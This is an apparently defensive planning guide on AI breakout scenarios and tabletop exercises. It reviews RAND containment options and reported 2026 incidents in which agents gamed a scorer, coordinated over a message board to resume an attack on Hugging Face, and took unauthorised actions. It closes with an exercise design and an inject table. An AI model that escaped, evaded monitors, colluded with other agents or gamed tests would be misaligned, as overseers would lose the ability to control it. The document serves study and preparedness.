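- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike.

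Vermeer doubts that all four could hold at once. Where responders know which buildings matter, they can cut the power instead.

The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. To stop routing traffic, nearly all the large backbone companies would need to act together, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the US. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would still leave private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people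 would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that use up the computing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would seek out its copies and remove them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer worries that a hunter under firm human control might be too constrained to win, while one without such constraints might become a second rogue AI. A hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find chips wherever it could.

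Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than restricting the internet or using an electromagnetic pulse, but highly speculative. Vermeer suggests trying the three in that order, with the pulse as an absolute last resort. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, would save AI tools for neutralisation because they don't quickly cut off the power, chips or networks an AI needs.

None of these measures suits four copies running on rented chips, and if an official proposes one at Easter, the others should reject it. Vermeer's conclusion that countries which have planned together can use many smaller, local measures instead of a single enormous one is more useful for Larkfield.

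### Hardening the world beforehand

Vermeer takes the weakness of these options as a reason to concentrate on prevention. Gruetzemacher sees more hope in making infrastructure harder to seize. People don't need to outwit a superintelligent machine if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that no machine can get around. Robots could be built with hardware that shuts them down unless people regularly send a cryptographic authorisation. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no hacker can disable.

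Other preparations would make containment less harmful. A government with plans for feeding people during a long network outage is more likely to order a shutdown when it has to. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience to the US government as an alternative to racing towards advanced AI or restricting it. Gruetzemacher adds that strong defences might deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but only if it weighs its chances, and some may not. OpenAI's agents, for example, spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

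The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* responds to a related RAND paper, which argues that many existing safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. The commentary objects that humans have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from the internet, and attackers can bypass encryption by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Weapons, food, water and self-driving cars would all need protection, and a superintelligence might invent a weapon that nobody had thought to guard against.

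To guard against manipulation, the RAND paper proposes requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one guard, it has a 0.1 percent chance of persuading three, provided that they decide independently. If it can try a thousand times, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 63 percent. Larkfield's weights got out despite a two-person rule because the second employee relied on the first instead of deciding independently.

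Time is the other difficulty. In its newsletter *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety expects that securing computers well enough to contain AI robustly will take years, while capabilities advance much faster. On that view, hardening computers can't replace slowing AI development.

These objections are strongest when the agent is a superintelligence. Hardening already works some of the time against today's agents, as the water utility in Monterrey showed by changing its default passwords. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar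 attack. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent as much as running the models it watches, according to estimates reported by TechSpot.

Defenders also need good models of their own. The chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools after Hugging Face found that it couldn't use leading American models for its defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models. The shortage of models that defenders can use is real despite the commercial motive, and Larkfield's billing firm would face it too.

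The hardening commentary raises objections to hardening but still favours trying it. Training one company's model to behave well doesn't change how anyone else's model behaves, whereas a well-defended power station is safer from all models.

### Whether the developer carries on

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that even an obvious escape attempt would convince developers to do either. He imagined a company that already relied on AI for most of its research. Some people there would want to stop, but others would dismiss the attempt as one more strange thing that models do, and competition would push the company to continue.

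After July 2026, OpenAI quarantined the research model and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

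But the break-in wasn't the only reason. OpenAI had also judged that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A week later it described them as a response to both the incident and Astra. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had contributed.

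Anthropic is a clearer example of a developer pausing training after finding that its models had misbehaved. Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. A developer may therefore slow down without an incident. The delay may not slow the technology much, since the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

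Shlegeris was too pessimistic about whether developers would slow down at all, but more accurate about how much they would. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reported in August that OpenAI still planned to release Astra, but later and with more safeguards. By November, the research group Epoch AI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its public rivals in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

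His harder case also remains untested. The July agents were trying to get a test result, not freedom, and OpenAI could stop using its research model and still have most of its research staff. A company whose AI did nearly all the research would lose much more by doing the same.

For Larkfield, a pause of two to six weeks in some kinds of training is a realistic default. A writer who chose a complete halt would have to explain it further and include investors in the scenario. In *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a fictional news report, a pause freezes trading in the company's shares, and analysts expect the shares to lose 50 to 70 percent of their value. The real pauses were too limited to test that prediction.

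A writer also shouldn't assume that Larkfield will explain what happened. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did or to let outside researchers investigate.

### Rivals and governments

If one company pauses, its rivals have time to catch up. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, yet still gain by continuing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

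The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

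The movement behind the open letter began before the July attack, so a scenario would mislead if it presented the letter as a result of it. The letter's opening lines, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, concern how close companies believe they are to automating AI research. Anthropic, which endorsed the letter along with OpenAI, had called for an option to slow or pause development before the attack, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The attack probably helped the letter get attention.

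In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calling on the labs to go further and immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". In the Larkfield scenario, rivals could plausibly sign a joint statement within days and tighten their own tests within weeks, while continuing most of their training.

Cooperation between states is harder. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai accepts that a meaningful pause would need American and Chinese labs to act under the same conditions, but it also describes Anthropic's proposal as part of a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. A Chinese official who receives a call about Larkfield's escaped model might also suspect a commercial motive.

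*Non-technical strategies* suggests that the United States and China could each hold a kill switch for the other's leading labs, with an international agency verifying the arrangement. Each government would gain some protection from the other's accidents, but would also give its main rival the power to stop its AI industry. An agent or a criminal who got hold of a switch could do the same.

Even a purely domestic kill switch can cause trouble abroad, because foreign customers have reason to dislike the idea that Washington could switch off systems they depend on. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly, including in a "loss of control scenario", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. The day before its sponsors introduced the bill, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reportedly told American diplomats to play down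 talk of a US "tech kill switch", as thezvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2*.

*The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a hope, common among AI safety advocates, that the danger will become so obvious that the US government "wakes up" and a treaty with China becomes thinkable. The July attack led to hearings, bills and investigations, so a scenario that goes from one contained breakout to a treaty needs something else to happen in between.

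### Bargaining with the agent

Vermeer leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, but says they are likely to be critical to an overall strategy. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* goes furthest of the published breakout scenarios, with a settlement that gives an AI territory in space. Larkfield has the much smaller goal of getting a list of the AI's copies.

Larkfield could offer to store the model's weights instead of deleting them, in exchange for a list of the agent's copies. But Larkfield can't tell whether a list of three copies is complete. If the list leaves out a fourth and Larkfield calls off the search, that copy will start the growth again. The agent also can't make Larkfield keep its promise once the copies are gone.

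An agent that is only trying to pass its test might stop if responders told it that the test was over, or that it had passed. The July agents readily took instructions from strangers. When one of them asked the others to hold back during the attack on Hugging Face, they waited. Another had stopped because it thought its next step was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A responder who found such a board could post an order to stop. Nobody has reported trying this, and it might warn the agents that somebody is watching.

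Persuading an agent to stop may also become impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make it harder for one agent to recruit another, but also harder for a stranger at the billing firm to talk one into stopping. Larkfield would need a way to prove to its agents that an order to stop is genuine, and would have to set that up before the test begins.

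## Running the scenario as an exercise

Larkfield can use a tabletop exercise to find out whether its staff would actually follow its rules about who may stop a test and use its list of cloud companies to call at Easter. The exercise takes a room, about a dozen people and a couple of hours.

### A question and a cast

Organisers need a question narrow enough for the session to answer, such as "Would a warning from the on-call engineer reach somebody who can stop every test before the weekend?" "Are we ready for a breakout?" is too broad, because a group can discuss it for two hours and feel satisfied without having answered it.

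The question determines who should take part. Larkfield can answer that one with only its own engineers and managers. If the question is whether ministers would act before they had proof, the exercise needs officials, and the facilitator can play the engineers over the phone.

People should play their own jobs, or jobs they have held, because someone guessing at what the police are allowed to do tends to invent powers they don't have. Where that isn't possible, a card printed with the relevant row of the responder table will prevent the worst mistakes.

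Organisers also have to decide whether to script the agent's actions in advance or have a person play it. The US Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), which covers exercises for finding weaknesses in military systems, uses a whole opposing team, alongside an operational team with a mission to carry out and a leadership team. Unlike a script, live opponents can exploit a careless plan, but they also make each session different, so it is hard to compare groups. A script is good enough for Larkfield because its agent is no cleverer than the agents of July 2026.

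If a person plays the agent, they should say only what the agent is trying to get. The facilitator should then decide whether the agent succeeds, so that nobody has to describe a method.

### Turns, injects and notes

An exercise runs in turns. In each turn the players hear what has happened, discuss it and decide what to do, and then the story jumps ahead. An inject is a piece of new information that the organisers give players during the exercise, such as an alert, a phone call or a news report. A scenario writer who has kept a separate timeline of what each party knew on each day can take most of the injects straight from it.

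Like the scenario text itself, an inject should include only what its recipient could have known and leave more than one defensible choice. "An AI agent has escaped from Larkfield" does neither. "A billing firm has found an intruder's notes on its server and asks whether this address is yours" is much better, since the player might reasonably check first, call a lawyer or stop the test.

Short sessions have room for very few injects. Even if 12 players spend 15 minutes on one, each has an average of only 75 seconds to speak. Two organisers who ran a 90-minute cyber game at a conference advise in The Cipher Brief against cramming in detail. They limited each scenario to one adversary and five or six actions that players had to respond to.

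The facilitator keeps time and answers questions, but only with what someone in the player's role could have found out by then. When a group gets stuck, the facilitator should usually wait rather than help, because the place where the group got stuck may be the most valuable result of the day.

At least one person should only take notes, because the options players reject and the questions nobody can answer take more attention to record than decisions do. The report should distinguish between what players did, what they asked for, and what the organisers infer. A brief summary within a few days is useful while people still remember the discussion, as long as it doesn't commit the organisers to a disputed finding.

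### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, describes in detail four runs of an exercise about rogue agents. The researchers ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, over two months from spring 2025. The scenario belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

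Each session takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. RAND kept the format light so that it could repeat the exercise with many different groups. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who then discuss courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs and recommend one to the president.

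The second turn is set about a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown. The players recommend a new course of action and reconsider their earlier advice.

The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, but players are to assume that technology and politics have barely changed. This probably prevents a lot of arguing about what AI will be able to do.

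The format comes from RAND's "Day After" method. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used the method to explore the consequences of nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. The full method has three steps: players face a developing crisis on "the day of", deal with its aftermath on "the day after", then return to "the day before" and ask what people could have done in the present to avert it. RAND keeps this last step, which it calls backcasting, in some of its AGI exercises.

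Dropping the third step would be a mistake in a breakout exercise. That step uses the same backwards search that led from Larkfield's escaped copies to an employee looking at a transfer request, but with a dozen people searching, some of whom may know how such requests really work.

### What the players did

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had carried out the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

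A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore waste time and also alienate the country whose cooperation the players would need in the second. Hugging Face's wrong guesses about its intruder in July 2026 were harmless by comparison, because locking the intruder out was the right response in any case.

Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, Smith and colleagues' term for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The term fits isolating data centres less well, because doing so might seriously disrupt their other customers.

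Three requests stood out:

- Rapid analysis of AI systems. Players wanted to know quickly who owned an attacking agent, what it could do, and whether the attack was an accident. Many noted that the people with the right skills mostly work for AI companies, so the government would need a partnership with them.
- Resilient infrastructure. They wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, in case the existing systems were beyond recovery.
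- A plan made in advance. It would have to cover how to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down. Players thought the US government had not done the necessary thinking.

All four groups wanted to counterattack in the second turn but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who also worked on this exercise, has since published serious doubts about using those weapons. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

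Two groups discussed what the public should do and couldn't agree. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

The July attack suggests that the players were right to ask for rapid analysis, though the first to need it was a private company.

The events in July also show two gaps in the design of RAND's exercise. All the players hear the same briefing, so the exercise can't show whether a warning would reach them. Warnings stalled for weeks even among OpenAI's own employees. The second gap is that the players are told who was responsible at the start of the second turn. Finding that out took a week in July, so the hardest part of the response would have happened between RAND's two turns.

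### How much four runs can show

Four exercises can't show how often a real government would choose to confront China in such a crisis.

Even if all four groups had recommended the same course, fewer than half of all such groups might prefer it. If 47 percent of groups would recommend it, all four would still do so about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four sessions had 50 players in total, but that doesn't give 50 independent observations, because people in a room influence each other.

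RAND deliberately invited players who knew about AI or were interested in it, so they weren't a random sample of decision-makers. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and one session had a single official among 12 players. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Real principals would also have their own lawyers and staff, and their careers would be at risk. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

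Four runs are much better at showing which questions come up. If half of all such groups would raise an issue, the chance that at least one of the four groups raises it is 94 percent. If only one group in ten would raise it, the chance is 34 percent with four runs and 65 percent with ten. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times, with 119 participants.

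The number of groups that raised an issue is a poor guide to its importance. Only one group in the Robot Insurgency runs pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so responders would need another way to communicate. The July attack later gave that concern some support.

RAND intends to wait for many more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best. In October 2025 Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, or about six per scenario, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. More runs will reduce the role of chance, but the players will still be analysts rather than cabinet members.

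Changing one thing at a time would help more. Half the groups could receive a reliable attribution in the first turn while the other half get the current version. If their recommendations then differed, RAND would have some evidence of the value of faster attribution. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for future runs, in which players might be able to attribute the attack quickly.

Players' opinions at the end of a session are uncertain evidence about the threat, because the exercise itself may have influenced them. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise, run six times in 1995, about a conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and attacked American computer systems. Players reached no strong consensus on how serious the threat was, but they almost always came to see it as more serious as they played. The exercise can't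 show whether they learned something or were swayed by two hours in a frightening story.

Lawson (2026) notes in *The Day After 2* that another RAND exercise from that period imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks. In the war with Iran under way when Lawson wrote, cyberattacks had so far been Iran's least effective response.

### Other exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 simulation, described in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), was closer to the Larkfield story. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Some represented US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign governments, including China's, so they had to share information across organisations, unlike RAND's single committee.

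The organisers later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. These complications are plausible, but they also give players reasons to stop thinking about the lab. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case. The published account lists the questions that teams considered but not their decisions, so it will be less useful to planners than RAND's.

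RAND's players wanted help from AI companies, but none of the roles in their exercise represented one. In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The session opened CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. An exercise like this is a good way to learn whom to call, which is what the victims of a breakout most need to know.

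The AI Futures Project's game covers far more time. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, during which AI improves as fast as in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to determine its values. The resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, though it wasn't evil.

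Adler admits that a superintelligence would make better plans than his own, so the later rounds of the game may overstate how well humans would do. The game is better suited to exploring how rivals and governments influence each other over years than to testing a response over hours. Its use of dice is still worth copying in a Larkfield session. The facilitator could toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the missing file contains weights or old logs, and give players the same evidence either way. Over several sessions, organisers could then judge groups by what they did with the evidence instead of by the outcome.

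Governments outside the United States have run exercises too. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. A full day leaves time to split into smaller groups, but senior officials are harder to book for a day than for two hours.

No published exercise seems to be based on the July attack yet. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted its part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* on a tabletop exercise at the think tank CSIS, in which members of Congress had to respond to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Because the attacker was a state, they could practise deterrence and retaliation, which are of little use against an agent trying to pass a test.

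AI companies hold their own exercises, mostly in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The cause might be agents that escape from a test or a person misusing a model. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it doesn't treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

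Curi reports that this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can shape the laws that follow a disaster. Lawson objects that such exercises can work like marketing to Congress, and that journalists then treat the companies' worry as evidence of the danger. He doesn't oppose planning, and accepts that some war games are serious research. To answer him, a company could publish what its exercises found wrong with its own response, as well as how bad the imagined attack was.

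### Six injects for Larkfield

The session below uses the third Larkfield scenario, in which the weights get out, and tests whether the people who hold each piece of evidence would get it to someone who can act. It needs about 12 players, from Larkfield, the billing firm, a cloud company, the police, the cyber agency and the government.

Each inject goes to one player, on a card. The others learn of it only if that player tells them. This is slower than briefing everyone together, but it tests whether players pass information on, which is where OpenAI's response failed.

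If players stop the test or refuse the transfer early, they have prevented the breakout. The facilitator should tell them so and write down what persuaded them, then ask them to continue as if a colleague had chosen differently. With a ten-minute introduction, there are 15 minutes for each inject and 20 for the closing question.

| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces | Sign that the group has missed the point |
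|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Friday 5 March, to Larkfield's on-call engineer: a hacking test has set off its third alert this week. The other two were harmless. | Pause the test or let it run | Players debate whether the alert is real, and nobody asks who may pause the test |
| 25 | That evening, to a second Larkfield employee: a large file transfer needs approval. A colleague has already approved it and gone home. | Approve, refuse or open the file first | The employee treats the colleague's approval as proof that somebody has checked the file |
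| 40 | Wednesday 10 March, to the billing firm's administrator: the intruders are locked out. They left notes that mention a test, and an address that nobody recognises. | Whom to tell, and whether to share the address | The firm announces a break-in but keeps back the one detail that Larkfield could search for |
| 55 | Saturday 13 March, to a national security official: an intelligence report blames a foreign state, with low confidence. The billing firm blames an AI agent. | What to do before anyone knows who is right | The group spends the whole 15 minutes choosing a culprit |
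| 70 | Friday 26 March, to Larkfield's head of security: the file contained the model's weights. Two cloud companies each have a customer who may be running a copy. | Suspend both accounts now, or watch them while looking for others | Somebody says "both copies", as if there could be only two |
| 85 | Saturday 27 March, to the cloud company's manager: records suggest another copy in a country that is on bad terms with the players' government. | Whether to tell that country's government, and who makes the call | Players draft a press statement before anyone has rung the people who can seize the chips |
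| 100 | Closing question, to everyone: when could somebody in this room first have stopped the breakout, using only what they knew at the time? | Which rule or contact to change first | The group picks a moment that looks important only because of what happened later |

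## Checking whether a scenario is sound

An exercise can leave its players more worried about a breakout without giving them any evidence that one is likely. A reviewer should therefore check a scenario before anyone plays it, and again before anyone uses it to argue for a budget.

### Detail that makes a story feel likely

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People who judge a combination of events more probable than one of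 its parts are making a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Professionals also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension, and gave an average of 0.47 percent. Nobody saw both versions, so the first group can't have taken its version to mean a suspension without an invasion, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

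The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, and breakout scenarios are full of such reasons. The loss of the weights is easier to believe if a Larkfield employee approved the transfer late on a Friday, but that detail makes the scenario less likely because it is one more thing that has to happen.

If a scenario has five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 33 percent. If each step is 50 percent likely, the chance is 3 percent. A reader could call every step "plausible" in either case.

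Counting cases helps people avoid this mistake. In another of their experiments, 65 percent of people made it when a question about heart attacks asked for percentages, but only 25 percent did when the question asked how many of 100 men. A reviewer can similarly ask in how many of 100 labs like Larkfield the engineer would let the test run. If the answer is 80, the next question is in how many of those 80 the second employee would approve the transfer. If each step happens in 80 percent of the remaining labs, the count falls from 100 to 80, 64, 51, 41 and 33.

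None of this shows that breakouts are unlikely, because many different paths can lead to the same outcome. If there were 20 independent paths to a loss of weights, each with a 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 46 percent.

But paths are seldom independent. Suppose all 20 begin with the same step, an agent trying to leave, which has an even chance of happening, and each path then needs four more steps at even odds. The total falls to about 36 percent, and adding more paths could never raise it above 50 percent. Evidence about the step that all the paths share changes the estimate most, so that step is worth finding.

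Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't make a scenario realistic either. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 52 percent. Lifland thinks his team probably should have included more of these events, even though critics would have attacked each one.

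### Agents that grow and responders who don't

A common fault is to expand the agent's abilities whenever that would help the plot. A sign of this is an ability that first appears in the same sentence as the obstacle it overcomes.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, criticizes extinction scenarios for spending tens of thousands of words on computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh argues that their writers assume the cleverer side always wins, even though moving material around the globe takes time and a coordinated attack is hard to prepare in secret. Using *AI 2027* as the main example is a little unfair, since its AI systems spend years building robots and factories before killing everyone. Its ending is still weaker than its build-up. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone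 below 50 percent, because keeping people alive would require so little from it.

The remedy is to set the agent's abilities on the assumption sheet before writing the plot. When the agent gets past an obstacle, the reviewer should be able to point to the row that allows it. If there is no such row, the writer should either have the agent fail or change the sheet and reread the earlier events, since an agent that can defeat identity checks in May might have been able to do so in March.

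Freezing the agent's abilities at today's level would also be a mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Forecasters with the best records on geopolitical events were among those who underestimated AI most, and AI experts were also too cautious. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so. An agent in a 2027 scenario should therefore improve, but on a schedule the writer sets in advance.

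Responders often have the opposite problem and don't react to events. A reviewer can check for this by underlining every verb that belongs to a responder. If the verbs are all "fail", "debate" and "remain unaware", the writer has stopped thinking about what responders would do. Real responders can be slow, but they learn. OpenAI repaired its package service badly in early July 2026, and later adopted a 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts. After each entry, the writer should ask what everyone who has just learned something would do before the next entry.

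Responders can also become wise too conveniently. Lifland's team tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the AI's misalignment within two or three months. They couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic, so their published ending has people getting rather lucky. Writers should report failed drafts like this so that planners can see which assumption was hardest to make work, although the difficulty may come partly from the limits of the writers' imagination.

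### One path taken for the plan

Lifland's team wrote a second ending for AI 2027 partly because a single one might have made them look too confident. Many readers still fixed on the year in the title. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that the team didn't know when AI like that in the scenario would arrive. The project had also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones followed.

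Planners need to write alternative scenarios themselves. The quickest check is to change one crucial assumption and see whether each recommendation still helps. A two-person rule for access to the model's weights doesn't protect the billing firm if the agent never touches the weights. Clear authority to stop a test helps whether or not the agent touches them.

The reviewer should also ask whether a passage describes what its writer expects to happen or what its writer hopes will happen. *AI 2040*, the same group's later scenario, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland describes it as partly prescriptive, with a US government that acts as its writers hope it would. That is reasonable in a scenario, but a planner who copied its officials into the Larkfield story would be testing the response with officials who perform unusually well.

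Some claims are worded so that no event could count against them. A classic example is "Investigators found no trace of the agent, which shows how well it hides." Finding a trace would also have supported the story. A sound scenario includes a prediction of something that should be visible by a certain date if the story is right.

*AI 2027* does this better than most scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. Most of the other predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

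However, a score for pace can count almost any failed prediction as late rather than wrong. Predictions about events that may never happen are more telling. For example, in the scenario, China has merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but nothing like this had visibly happened by then.

### The argument over *AI 2027*'s dates

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the computational physicist titotal, is the most detailed criticism of the scenario. It criticizes the calculation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

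One version of the calculation uses METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The authors started from 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave about 40 percent of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is then

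4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. As titotal concedes, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a while, but this one would need good evidence. The original model didn't allow for uncertainty about the 10 percent.

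The critique ends with six curves that arguably all fit the same data. Their dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder range from mid-2026 to never. The physicist endorses none of the curves and offers no alternative forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections, dropped one of their arguments and paid titotal $500. They admitted that a graph they had shared online didn't show a typical run of the model. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and argued that any forecast of something so new has to rely partly on judgement.

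That defence is reasonable, but it concerns judgement, while many readers were impressed by the graphs. Lifland has since told AXRP that the team did the timeline work fairly late, when moving the story to another year would have taken a lot of work. The team therefore used the model mostly to explain its reasoning, and the model had little effect on the date. A reviewer who sees a date next to a calculation should ask whether the date was chosen before the calculation was done.

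Both authors then changed their minds more than once. The table gives the year by which each thought there was an even chance of AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
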